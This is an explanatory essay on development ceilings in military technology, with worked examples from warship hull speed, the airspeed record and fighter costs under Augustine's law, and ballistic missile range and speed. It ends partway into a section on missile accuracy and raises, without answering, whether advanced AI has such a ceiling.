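# Development ceilings on military technologies, and whether advanced AI has one

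## What a development ceiling is, and the five kinds

Large warships sail at about 30 knots (56 kilometres an hour), roughly the speed of warships a century ago. Computer chips have kept improving. Around 1970 manufacturers could fit several thousand transistors, the switches that carry out a computer's operations, on one chip. By 2000 they could fit about 10 million, and by 2015 more than a billion. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon's 2018 survey for the Brookings Institution, gives both sets of figures, and data from the navy and manufacturers support them. The U.S. Navy lists the speed of the destroyers it first deployed in 1991 as "in excess of 30 knots", and an older edition of its fact file, *Destroyers*, uses the same words for a class first deployed in 1975. NVIDIA, the chip designer, says its Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors,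 as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Rubin joins two pieces of silicon in one package, so the fair comparison is about 168 billion, tens of millions of times the figure for 1970.

A development ceiling is a level of performance, on a stated measure, beyond which a technology does not advance or further advance brings no military gain. Warship speed is at such a ceiling. The term is not a settled one. People who study technology write about plateaus, maturity, saturation and diminishing returns, and people who study nuclear strategy write about sufficiency, often meaning much the same thing.

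The words "on a stated measure" matter most in that definition. A performance measure is a quantity by which people judge a technology, such as speed, range, explosive power or accuracy, and any one weapon has several. The F-16 and the F-22 are American fighters a generation apart, and both have a top speed of about twice that of sound. Yet the F-22 can fly faster than sound without afterburners (which burn extra fuel in the exhaust for a burst of thrust), carries better sensors, and is much harder to detect by radar. Fighters kept improving even though they had more or less stopped getting faster. A claim that a weapon "has reached its ceiling" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

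### The five kinds

A physical ceiling is a limit set by a law of nature, so no design can pass it. Seawater, for example, absorbs light and radio waves. Blue-green light penetrates furthest of any colour, but only to about 100 metres, and radio waves of extremely low frequency reach nearly ten times as far. In the 1990s some American defence writers predicted that new sensors would soon make the oceans transparent, and O'Hanlon replied that research cannot change how water absorbs radiation. Navies work around this limit by hunting submarines mainly with sound, which water carries well.

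An engineering ceiling comes from the materials and designs that engineers know at the time. Most internal-combustion engines turn 20 to 30 per cent of the heat in their fuel into motion, about half of the theoretical maximum. Physics sets that maximum, but engineers can raise the current 20 to 30 per cent with a new design or alloy. They have made similar improvements for decades. For example, the power that a car engine delivers for its size rose by about a third between 2000 and 2018.

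The Seawolf, an attack submarine that the United States designed late in the Cold War, reached a cost ceiling, the point at which the next improvement costs more than states will pay. By some reports it was up to ten times quieter than earlier submarines, and it could dive much deeper than others. The design worked, but after the Cold War ended the government apparently no longer thought these benefits worth the money, and it cut the programme severely. Governments can move a cost ceiling by changing their budgets, manufacturers by building more cheaply, and opponents by becoming more or less threatening. The designers of the F-35 fighter faced the same kind of limit, and made it less stealthy than the older F-22 to keep the price near $100 million an aircraft.

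A technology reaches a usefulness ceiling when more performance would add nothing to what the weapon can achieve, even though the technology could go further and the state might well be able to afford it. Explosive power is the standard example. If a warhead already destroys everything its owner wants to destroy at the target, doubling its power adds nothing. This ceiling moves when the task changes. More explosive power becomes worth having if a defender digs a deeper bunker or a planner picks harder targets.

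States can also set an agreed ceiling, by treaty or by mutual restraint. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions has never entered into force, but O'Hanlon wrote in 2018 that the major nuclear powers had respected it since the 1990s and that, in his judgement, it had impeded fundamentally new work on nuclear explosives. The states that made such a ceiling can move it by renegotiating, withdrawing or cheating. Because removing it takes no scientific discovery, it is the quickest of the five to disappear.

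One measure can have several of these ceilings at different heights, and observers see only the lowest. In the 1990s, submarines stopped getting quieter because they reached a cost ceiling, although American engineers had shown they could build much quieter ones. A flat line on a graph of submarine noise would not have revealed that quieter submarines were possible.

### The S-curve, and why a flat stretch proves little

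Most writing about ceilings starts from a graph of a technology's performance against the effort put into it, measured in money or working years. The curve is S-shaped. Progress is slow at first, while researchers learn and fail. It speeds up once an industry settles on one basic design and refines it, then slows again as that design nears its limits and each further gain takes more effort than the last. Foster, who gave the curve its best-known form in a 1986 book, used sailing ships as an example. However well a builder shapes the hull and sails, the efficiency with which sails turn wind into motion limits the ship's speed.

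The S-curve fits the past development of many technologies, including cars, cement and turbojets. It is harder to use for forecasting, because an observer cannot tell whether a flat stretch is the top of the curve. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare recommends using the curve to raise questions, such as which performance measure to plot, and warns that it is "not a magic forecasting tool".

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, showed how badly such a forecast can go wrong even when it rests on correct physics. Her case was optical lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. The finer the lines it can print, the more transistors fit on a chip. From 1977 onwards experts predicted that the method was nearly finished and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it. They reasoned from a standard formula in optics:

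smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k is a constant that sums up the quality of the rest of the process. The experts took 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as the shortest practical wavelength, 0.167 as the largest practical aperture and 1.0 as the value of k. From these values, they correctly calculated a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

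The error was in the inputs. A larger aperture prints finer lines but reduces the depth of focus, which is how far the silicon can sit too high or too low before the image blurs. Chip makers of the time wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Depth of focus falls with the square of the aperture, while feature size falls only in proportion to it. When Henderson combined the two formulas, the threefold requirement alone limited the aperture to 0.167. The limit therefore came largely from manufacturing practice rather than optics. Chip makers then learned to work with a ratio of about one to one, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5, and Nikon and Canon learned to build the bigger lenses. Better light-sensitive coatings and tighter process control brought k down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories. By the early 1990s the expected limit had dropped to about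 0.2 micrometres, a seventh of the original figure, and optical lithography still dominated the industry.

Of the five kinds of ceiling, the experts had found an engineering ceiling but called it a physical one. Henderson's study cannot show how often such forecasts fail, because she chose a technology famous for outlasting predictions of its end. It does show that a calculation from physics is only as reliable as the practical assumptions behind it, and that people inside an industry may no longer notice they are making such assumptions.

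*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared nine ways of predicting the performance of 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 years of data in all when each technology's years are counted separately. Smooth curves, both S-shaped and exponential, predicted less accurately than a model in which performance stands still for an irregular period and then jumps by an irregular amount. Technologies with longer average waits between jumps also tended to make larger ones. The clearest case, from related work by Sood and Tellis, is gas-discharge lighting, which stagnated for many years and lost its lead to a rival kind of lamp, then improved enough after almost 20 years to take the lead back. An observer who declared a ceiling in year fifteen would have been wrong, even though the performance record up to then seemed to show one.

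These were commercial technologies that firms competed to improve. Weapons have fewer buyers and longer development times, so the lengths of the waits may not apply to them, but the caution about flat stretches probably does.

### Slow progress, a ceiling, and a loss of interest

Three different situations produce a line that looks flat, and it is easy to take any of them for the others.

Slow progress can add up to a large improvement. In the second half of the twentieth century engineers cut the fuel that jet engines burn for a given load and distance by two-thirds, with most of the reduction coming by 1980. Between 2000 and 2018 they cut it by roughly another third. Computer chips have improved much faster, but even a technology that gains 20 per cent every twenty years gains about 150 per cent in a century, and a military planner who assumes it has stopped improving will greatly underestimate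 it over that period.

At a ceiling, people keep trying and the measure does not move, or it moves and nobody fights any better for it.

Loss of interest means that people have stopped trying to improve a technology, even though it might have further to go. Some years before 2018 the US Air Force changed from a military jet fuel to a commercial one and, in O'Hanlon's view, arguably accepted slightly worse performance to save money. A graph of fuel performance would level off and then dip because of cost, not chemistry. A usefulness ceiling is one common cause of lost interest, but a government may also lose interest because an enemy has collapsed or because it wants to spend the money on another programme. In those cases the interest can come back.

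To tell the three apart, an analyst has to look at effort as well as results. Henderson plotted the progress of lithography twice, once against the calendar and once against the person-years firms had spent on research. A ceiling is the likely explanation if performance stays flat while spending continues, but flat performance after spending has stopped isn't evidence either way. This check is often hard to make for weapons because governments keep much of the spending secret.

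Predictions of a ceiling can also be self-fulfilling. Engineers who think a technology has hit its limit move their money and talent to a rival, and the old technology then stops improving. Henderson cites work on disk drives in which this happened. Optical lithography kept improving, although IBM alone put over a billion dollars into the X-ray alternative.

### Absolute and relative measures

Speed in knots, range in kilometres and explosive power in tons of TNT are absolute measures, because their values don't depend on what the enemy has.

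The value of a relative measure depends on what the opponent has. Stealth is relative because the same aircraft becomes less stealthy when the other side builds a better radar. The noise a submarine makes is an absolute quantity, but whether it stays hidden depends on the opponent's sonar. O'Hanlon thinks submarines are probably growing quieter faster than sonar is growing more sensitive. In 2006 a Chinese diesel-electric submarine surfaced within about five miles of an American aircraft carrier that had not detected it.

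A relative measure has no natural stopping point while both sides keep working, because each improvement on one side lowers the other side's score and gives it a reason to respond. Air-to-air missiles have gained some speed and range since the 1970s, but much of the recent innovation in them has gone into sensors and into defeating countermeasures, the decoys and jamming that aircraft use to try to escape. Competition can therefore continue at full pace on relative measures even when absolute measures are near a ceiling.

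### Arms control, and limits on numbers or on quality

States sometimes try to stop such contests by agreement. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons, or their features, applications or means of delivery. The agreement need not be a treaty. They also count tacit restraint, such as the United States and the Soviet Union holding back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

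Quantitative limits restrict how many weapons a state may have. The New START treaty, for example, let the United States and Russia build certain nuclear weapons but limited how many each could possess. Agreed ceilings come from qualitative limits, which restrict what a weapon may be or do. Under a purely quantitative limit, two states with equal and frozen numbers can still compete to make each weapon better, and the freeze may even give them a reason to.

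Qualitative limits have their own difficulty because someone must define the forbidden quality in words. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. In its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, Germany released the gas from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. The negotiators of the later ban on blinding lasers prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, rather than limiting a laser's power, which engineers could have worked around. Lamberth and Scharre judge that ban a success so far.

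When people ask whether states could agree to limit advanced AI, they usually compare it to nuclear weapons. Did nuclear agreements become possible partly because more explosive power had stopped being worth having? And does AI have a similar ceiling on any measure, a point beyond which further gains in capability would stop being possible, affordable or useful?

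## Ships and aircraft: limits of speed and cost

Physics makes extra speed expensive for warships and fighters, and for ships we can estimate how expensive. People usually say this is why both stopped getting faster, but it does not explain why some newer ships and fighters are slower than older ones.

### Why large warships stay near 30 knots

A ship's engines work mainly against friction between the hull and the water, and against wave-making resistance, which is the drag from the waves the hull raises as it pushes water aside. Friction matters most at low speed. As the ship speeds up, a growing share of the power goes into making waves.

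The Victorian engineer William Froude worked out how those waves depend on speed, in experiments that Naval Gazing's *Ship Resistance and Speed* (2020), a post on a naval history blog, describes. He built models of two hull shapes, each in lengths of 3, 6 and 12 feet, and towed them through creeks and harbours. A 3-foot model raised a wave as long as itself at about 2.3 knots, a 6-foot model at 3.3 knots and a 12-foot model at 4.6 knots. A hull four times as long had to go twice as fast to make the same pattern, so what matters is speed divided by the square root of length. Engineers now write this as the Froude number:

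Froude number = V ÷ √(gL)

V is the ship's speed, L its length at the waterline and g the acceleration due to gravity. Hulls of the same shape at the same Froude number make the same wave pattern at different scales and meet nearly the same wave-making resistance per ton.

In deep water, a wave of length λ travels at √(gλ/2π). The waves a ship makes keep pace with it, so they grow longer as it speeds up. At a certain speed, the hull speed, one wave is as long as the waterline, with a crest at the bow and the next crest at the stern. Putting L in place of λ gives a Froude number of about 0.4, or in everyday units:

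hull speed in knots ≈ 1.34 × √(waterline length in feet)

Beyond that speed, the stern drops towards the trough while the bow rides up the crest, so the ship is effectively climbing its own bow wave. For a destroyer with a 500-foot waterline, the square root of the length is 22.4 and the hull speed is 30 knots.

Suppose a navy wants that destroyer to reach 40 knots. Resistance grows with at least the square of speed in this range, and power is resistance multiplied by speed, so power grows with at least the cube. Going from 30 to 40 knots therefore takes about 2.4 times the power, and probably more, because the cube rule leaves out the extra wave-making resistance above hull speed. The ship also burns at least 1.8 times as much fuel per mile, so a full tank takes it little more than half as far. The designer could lengthen the ship instead, but a hull speed of 40 knots needs a waterline of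 about 890 feet, longer than the battleship *Iowa*'s.

Navies can still buy their way past hull speed, as Naval Gazing's figures for four American classes show:

| Class | Hull speed (knots) | Top speed (knots) | Horsepower per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Iowa* (battleship, 1940s) | 39.3 | about 33 | 3.9 |
| *Cleveland* (cruiser, 1940s) | 32.8 | about 33 | 8.4 |
| *Arleigh Burke* (destroyer, 1990s) | 28.9 | 31 | 12 |
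| *Fletcher* (destroyer, 1940s) | 25.7 | 35 | 22.2 |

The small destroyer *Fletcher* beat its hull speed by more than a third because its engines were so powerful for its weight. *Hull Speed (Maximum Cruise)* on Chuck Hill's CG Blog (2017) calls the hull-speed rule a gross oversimplification, since the shape of the hull below the water also matters a great deal. It gives a rough upper limit for an ordinary hull, in knots, of twice the square root of the length in feet, or about 45 knots for a 500-foot destroyer.

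So 30 knots is not a physical ceiling, although O'Hanlon attributes the limited performance of large ships to basic physics. Physics determines how steeply the required power rises with speed, but navies choose how much power to install. American destroyers even became slower. The *Fletcher* reached 35 knots in the 1940s, while the *Arleigh Burke* reaches 31 despite half a century of improvements in engines. The comparison overstates the decline, because the *Fletcher* reached 35 knots on trials in calm water and would have been much slower in rough seas. The designers of the *Arleigh Burke* gave up some top speed to improve its performance in rough seas.

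Warship speed therefore has mainly a cost ceiling, with a usefulness ceiling probably not far above it. Once carriers had taken over from battleships, fleets struck mostly with aircraft, so ship speed mattered less in battle. A ship that is ten knots faster travels ten more nautical miles in an hour, a distance an aircraft flying at 500 knots covers in 72 seconds.

### Hulls that get around the rule

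The rule applies to displacement hulls, which float by pushing aside their own weight in water. A ship that rises partly or wholly out of the water makes much smaller waves at a given speed.

A planing hull, like a speedboat's, does this with a flat or shallow V-shaped bottom. At high speed the water pushes up on the bottom, and the boat skims over the surface. The boat has to be light and powerful for its size, and it slams hard into waves.

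A hydrofoil has underwater wings that lift its hull out of the water. The US Navy ran six *Pegasus*-class hydrofoils, which weighed about 240 tons each and could reach 48 knots. A much larger one is hard to build because doubling every dimension of the ship multiplies its weight by eight but the area of its wings by only four. Near 50 knots, low pressure around the wings also makes the water start to boil, which damages the wings and reduces their lift.

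Surface-effect ships ride on a cushion of air. Fans blow the air into the space between two narrow side hulls, and flexible seals at the bow and stern hold it in. A 100-ton American test craft passed 90 knots in 1980, three times the speed of a destroyer. By then the navy had cancelled plans for a 3,000-ton version. The fans use additional power, the seals wear out, and every ton of cargo adds to the weight the cushion must support.

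O'Hanlon mentions a few more recent exceptions, including the two designs of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small American warship that can exceed 40 knots, and the *Stiletto*, an experimental boat whose hull captures its own wake. All of these are small compared with a carrier, and they give up range, payload or comfort in heavy seas for speed. New designs can thus raise the speed limit for small craft, but nobody has found one that does so for a ship of 10,000 tons or more at a price a navy would accept.

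### The airspeed record, 1903 to 1976

Aircraft speeds rose far more than ship speeds before leveling off. The official speed record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power shows both the rise and the plateau. Its first entry is the Wright brothers' first flight, which was slow over the ground because they flew into a strong headwind.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (miles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
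| 1903 | Wright Flyer | about 7 over the ground |
| 1913 | Deperdussin monoplane | 127 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C | 267 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | 441 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor (jet) | 606 |
| 1955 | F-100C | 822 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,132 |
| 1965 | YF-12A | 2,070 |
| 1976 | SR-71A | 2,193 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) measured how quickly the airspeed record rose, using a Wikipedia list that its researchers had not checked. The record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until 1955, and by 129 a year between 1955 and 1965. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised it in one step by as much as the earlier trend would have in 19 years. After 1965 the pace fell to about 11 miles per hour a year, and the record has not risen since 1976. If the 1955 to 1965 trend had continued, the record would now be nearly 10,000 miles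 per hour.

The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, has held the speed record for crewed jet aircraft for fifty years. This is weak evidence about how fast such aircraft could fly, because governments stopped building aircraft to beat the record.

### Heat, fuel and turning

Going faster makes an aircraft hot. When air comes to a stop against the nose, its energy of motion turns into heat. The resulting temperature is:

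T0 = T(1 + 0.2M²)

T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), T0 is the temperature of the stopped air, and M is the Mach number, or speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. The 0.2 comes from how air stores heat and is a good approximation at these speeds.

Between about 11 and 20 kilometres up, the air is at roughly 217 kelvin, or −56°C. At Mach 2 the formula gives 217 × 1.8 = 391 kelvin, or 118°C, and at Mach 3 it gives 217 × 2.8 = 608 kelvin, or 335°C. Going from Mach 2 to Mach 3 raises the speed by half but more than doubles the temperature rise above the outside air, because that rise is proportional to the square of the Mach number.

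Aluminium alloys, the usual material for airframes, weaken if they spend long periods much above 120 or 130°C. Concorde was mostly aluminium and had a limit of 127°C at the nose. The formula gives about Mach 2.05 for that temperature, close to Concorde's cruising speed. Titanium alloys keep useful strength up to around 400°C, which corresponds to a little over Mach 3.2. The SR-71 was mostly titanium and flew at about that speed. Titanium costs much more than aluminium and is harder to cut and shape.

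These limits apply to sustained speed. Most of the skin stays cooler than the nose, and a fighter that dashes for a few minutes slows down before the heat soaks through its structure. Nickel alloy also allows higher speeds than titanium. The X-15, an American rocket plane with a nickel-alloy skin, reached Mach 6.7 in 1967, although it doesn't count for the record above because a bomber carried it into the air. Each new material raised the limit, so heating sets an engineering ceiling.

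An aircraft flying at top speed runs out of fuel long before its airframe would melt. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form around an aircraft and sharply increase drag. This is why, as O'Hanlon put it in ChinaTalk's *War in Taiwan*, designers tend to want most aircraft to fly at around 500 miles per hour. Most fighters use their afterburners to get well past the speed of sound. Afterburners increase thrust by roughly half but burn fuel several times as fast, so a fighter can hold its top speed for only a few minutes if it also has to get home.

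Speed also makes turning harder. The acceleration in a turn is V²/r, where r is the radius of the turn, and a trained pilot in a pressure suit can briefly bear about nine times the force of gravity. At that limit, a fighter at Mach 0.9 needs a radius of about 0.8 kilometres. At Mach 2 it needs about 4 kilometres, and in thin air the wings usually can't generate enough force to turn even that tightly. The pilot's body therefore limits how a fast aircraft can manoeuvre, but not its speed in a straight line, and an aircraft without a pilot can turn without this limit.

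### Whether fighters could have gone faster

In the 1950s speed and height were a bomber's main protection, since an interceptor had to climb and catch it. Guided missiles weakened this protection. In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane that was flying too high for any fighter to reach. The following year the United States dropped its plan to buy the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at Mach 3, and kept only the prototypes.

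By the 1970s the American Phoenix air-to-air missile could reach Mach 5, according to O'Hanlon. A missile at that speed would catch an aircraft 30 kilometres ahead of it in about 34 seconds if the aircraft flew at Mach 2, and in about 51 seconds if it flew at Mach 3. The extra 17 seconds can matter, because a missile's motor burns out early and the missile then slows down. No enemy ever shot down an SR-71, which flew at more than Mach 3 for long stretches at the edge of the usable atmosphere. But the United States needed a specialised and very expensive aircraft to sustain that speed and altitude.

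Fighters stopped at about Mach 2 even though faster ones could be built. The YF-12A, which set the 1965 speed record, was the prototype of a Mach 3 interceptor that the United States chose not to put into production. Top speeds then fell, whereas if fighters had reached a technical limit, one would expect manufacturers to have kept trying to exceed it and each new fighter to have come close to it. The F-15 of the 1970s could reach about Mach 2.5, and the F-16, which followed it, about Mach 2. The F-35, which entered service with the US Air Force in 2016, has a top speed of Mach 1.6, even though its engine has about twice the thrust of the F-16's.

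Air forces worked on improving other qualities. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine’s Law*, a study of American fighter costs, notes that the generation of fighters from about 1970 to 1990 emphasised manoeuvrability over pure speed and drew on lessons from the air war over Vietnam. Fighters that could reach Mach 2 had done nearly all their fighting there at much lower speeds.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, had a huge territory to defend against fast bombers and reconnaissance aircraft, so it was willing to pay for more speed. It built the MiG-25, an interceptor made largely of steel that could reach about Mach 2.8.

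Fighter top speed is therefore at a usefulness ceiling, with some qualifications. Aluminium probably explains why fighters clustered around Mach 2, and a faster fighter might have been worth building if speed had been cheap. Sustained speed is also still useful. The F-22 can fly supersonically without afterburners, which lets it cover ground quickly and gives its missiles a faster start.

### Augustine's law

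Fighters kept improving in other ways and became far more expensive. In 1979 Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive and former defence official, plotted the price of military aircraft from 1910 onwards and found that it had risen about fourfold every ten years, much faster than the defence budget. He extended both trends until they met and concluded, as a joke with a serious point, that in 2054 the whole budget would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and the Navy would have to share.

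Forty years later, Johnstone checked Augustine's forecast that the cost of a fighter would rise fourfold every decade, or about 15 per cent a year. At that rate, a fighter would have cost $6.24 billion by 2019. Johnstone puts the actual cost at $146 million, so the forecast was more than 40 times too high. Augustine's implied figure for the whole American economy in 2019 was off by only 7 per cent.

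The law's method was weak, as well as its result. Augustine did not adjust for inflation, which raised American consumer prices about 26-fold between 1913 and 2019, or for the number of aircraft in each order, although smaller orders cost more per aircraft. It is also unclear whether he counted spare parts, support equipment and the original development work, which make a large difference to the price of a fighter.

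Johnstone tried to correct for these things. He compared the price, in 2018 dollars, of the hundredth aircraft of each of 23 American types. A 30,000-pound fighter of the first jet generation would have cost about $12 million, and one of the F-22's generation about $113 million. Between 1949 and 2019, prices per pound rose 4.4 per cent a year after adjusting for inflation. Since 1980 growth has slowed to about 4 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, roughly one and a half times the inflation rate. (He writes in his conclusion that the 4 per cent excludes inflation, but his calculation includes it.) Johnstone has a connection to Lockheed, which makes the F-22 and the F-35, so he is not a disinterested judge of whether fighters are worth their price.

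Augustine thought that prices correlated more closely with the date than with speed, weight or any other measure of performance. Johnstone disagrees, because prices closely track a combined score for payload, range, speed, sensors and other qualities. A fighter of the 1970s scores about five times as high as one from around 1950. But both price and performance rose over time, so their close match can't show that one caused the other. The scores also stop before the stealth fighters, which are the most expensive of all.

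*Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds prices up to 2024 and draws a gloomier conclusion from them. It cites an official estimate of $300 million for the planned crewed successor to the F-22, which is very high but still far below Augustine's line. CSIS uses a slower version of his law, in which prices rise tenfold every twenty years. Even at that rate, a fighter that started on his line in 1980, at about $27 million, would have cost some $2.4 billion by 2019.

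The F-35 is the best guide to recent prices because the United States and its allies have bought so many. Lockheed Martin (2019) announced that the price of the F-35A, the Air Force's version, had fallen below $80 million, including the engine. Costs have risen since then. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon's estimate for acquiring the whole American fleet has gone up by about $51 billion, of which $19 billion is for development and $32 billion is for items such as spare parts and a new radar. The radar is so late that the Pentagon has had to accept some aircraft without one. The F-35A costs $92 million in the latest contracts, up 11.5 per cent from $82.5 million in the previous ones, according to Breaking Defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More* attributes the higher prices partly to inflation and partly to new equipment.

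The price rose from just under $80 million to $92 million in seven years, an increase of about 2 per cent a year, which is less than general inflation. At Augustine's rate of 15 per cent a year, it would have passed $200 million.

### What governments gave up to afford them

A government that faces a higher price can pay more, accept a less capable aircraft or buy fewer. The United States has done all three. The F-35's designers accepted less stealth than the F-22 has, and orders have shrunk. By Johnstone's count, manufacturers were building first-generation jet fighters at an average rate of 510 a year when they reached the hundredth aircraft. The equivalent rate was 78 a year for the F-16's generation and 33 for the F-22's. CSIS says the Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in the 2025 fiscal year, 72 per cent fewer than it bought in 1985.

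Rising unit costs and shrinking orders can reinforce each other. A factory that builds fewer aircraft spreads its fixed costs over fewer units, which raises the price of each. FlightGlobal reported that the estimated unit cost of the F-35A rose when the Air Force cut its maximum rate from 80 a year to 60. Johnstone suspects that the influence runs mainly the other way, with air forces buying fewer fighters because each one costs more or can do more, but his data can't settle the question.

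Fleets have not shrunk to anything like one aircraft, however. The Pentagon first planned to buy 2,852 F-35s and later reduced that to 2,443, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Manufacturers had built more than 1,345 F-35s, counting all versions and customers, by August 2026, American Machinist (2026) reported. But *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that the share of time the American aircraft could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The number of usable aircraft can therefore fall even while the fleet grows.

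All this fits a cost ceiling. As prices rise, states order fewer units and compromise on design well before the price reaches a level they would refuse to pay. Augustine extended his cost curve upwards without asking what would stop it, but it had to flatten eventually because no government would spend its whole defence budget on one aircraft. The lithography experts made a similar mistake when they declared a limit without asking what might move it.

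The ceiling depends partly on how a government buys its weapons. CSIS points out that cars and computer chips improved enormously while their prices hardly rose, so complexity alone can't explain the cost of fighters. It also cites the Falcon 9 rocket, which NASA's cost model predicted would cost nearly $4 billion to develop in the usual government way. SpaceX developed it for about $400 million, including the cost of a smaller predecessor.

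The US Air Force hopes for a similar saving from uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside its fighters. The uncrewed aircraft cost an estimated $25 million to $30 million each, whereas the programme they grew out of had aimed for $3 million.

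## Missiles: limits of range, speed and accuracy

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then lets its warhead coast to the target under gravity. The first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) flew in the late 1950s. Within a few years they had all the range their owners needed and were already close to the highest useful speed for a ballistic missile. But their accuracy was poor, and engineers kept improving it for thirty years.

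### Range

The Earth is about 40,000 kilometres around, so no target is more than about 20,000 kilometres from any launch site. Most are much closer. Moscow, for example, is roughly 8,000 kilometres from the American missile fields in North Dakota.

In August 1957 the Soviet R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. Less than three years later, *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* (1960) estimated how far the American Atlas could carry different payloads. It could fly 10,200 kilometres with 5,000 pounds (about 2,300 kilograms) and 16,100 kilometres with 2,000 pounds, four-fifths of the way to the farthest point on Earth. These figures came from simulations, but they show how much range a designer could gain by reducing the payload.

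Later American missiles have not needed to fly so far. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Design Characteristics of United States Missiles* (2012) lists a range of more than 13,000 kilometres for the land-based Minuteman III and more than 7,600 for the submarine-launched Trident II. The Peacekeeper, which entered service in 1986, could fly 9,600 kilometres, according to *The US ICBM Programme*, a post on the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. It carried ten warheads. Range had reached a usefulness ceiling, so designers, who had better rockets than in 1960, used them to carry more warheads rather than to fly further.

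That ceiling depends on the launch site and the route. The first American submarine missile, the Polaris of 1960, had a range of only about 2,200 kilometres, and each increase in range gave submarines more ocean to hide in. An attacker might also choose a longer route to avoid the defender's radars. A target 10,000 kilometres away by the direct route is 30,000 kilometres away in the opposite direction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), China has reportedly tested a weapon that goes into orbit before descending on its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, whereas the American warning system faces mainly north.

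### Speed

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* traces how fast a weapon could have crossed the Atlantic at different dates. Before 1957, the limit was the speed of the fastest crewed ship or aircraft, armed or not, that could make the crossing.

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's ships, second voyage | 5.8 |
| 1884 | *Oregon* (steamship) | 18.6 |
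| 1919 | First World War bomber | 106 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 |
| 1957 | R-7 | about 10,000 |

The R-7 was about 35 times as fast as the Constellation. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. It is unsure of the R-7's speed, but thinks it averaged at least 5,000 knots. It ends the series with the R-7 because, as far as it knows, later ICBMs have not been much faster.

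A rocket speeds up by throwing hot gas out behind it. The rocket equation gives the speed it can gain, ignoring gravity and air resistance:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. To reach a target some 9,000 kilometres away, a missile must be travelling at about 7 kilometres per second when its engines stop. With a typical exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, the mass ratio is e^(7/3), or about 10.3, so propellant makes up 90 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch. Overcoming gravity and air resistance requires roughly another kilometre per second, which raises the ratio to about 14.

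The remaining mass has to include the tanks and engines as well as the warhead. Suppose a 100-ton rocket needs one ton of tanks and engines for every ten tons of propellant. To gain 7 kilometres per second in a single stage, it would burn 90.3 tons of propellant and need 9 tons of tanks and engines, leaving less than 0.7 tons for the payload. Staging avoids much of this problem by dropping empty tanks and engines on the way up, so the rocket no longer has to accelerate them. If two stages each supply half the speed, a rocket of the same mass can carry 5.9 tons, almost nine times as much. The Atlas used a partial version of this method, dropping two of its three main engines after 135 seconds. With a 5,000-pound payload, it weighed 265,190 pounds at launch and 12,642 pounds at the end of powered flight.

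More stages or more propellant would make a missile faster still, as launches of probes to other planets show. But beyond a certain speed a ballistic warhead can no longer come down on its target. The speed of a low circular orbit is √(gR), or 7.9 kilometres per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius. At that speed a warhead moving parallel to the ground falls no faster than the Earth curves away beneath it.

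The least speed that will reach a given target follows from the same quantities:

v² = gR × 2s ÷ (1 + s)

where s is the sine of half the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the Earth's centre. Ignoring the atmosphere and the Earth's rotation, a range of 5,000 kilometres takes 5.9 kilometres per second, 10,000 takes 7.2 and 20,000 takes 7.9. A missile that can fly a quarter of the way round the world therefore needs only about 10 per cent more speed to reach any point on Earth.

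Some extra speed is useful because it allows a flatter and shorter path, called a depressed trajectory. The usual high arc takes about half an hour to cover 10,000 kilometres. Even at orbital speed just above the ground, with no air resistance, a warhead would take 21 minutes. Above orbital speed, it must climb steeply to come down on the same target, and it arrives later. A missile could make the trip in less than 21 minutes only by carrying enough propellant to push itself back down towards the Earth.

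Orbital speed is a physical ceiling for a warhead in free fall, and the first ICBM, the R-7, came close to it. Its designers planned for 13,000 knots (6.7 kilometres per second), which is 85 per cent of orbital speed.

### Accuracy

The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads fall. A smaller CEP is better. If the misses scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, then:

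share landing within distance r = 1 − 0.5^((r ÷ CEP)²)

With a CEP of 100 metres, half the warheads land within 100 metres and 94 per cent within 200.

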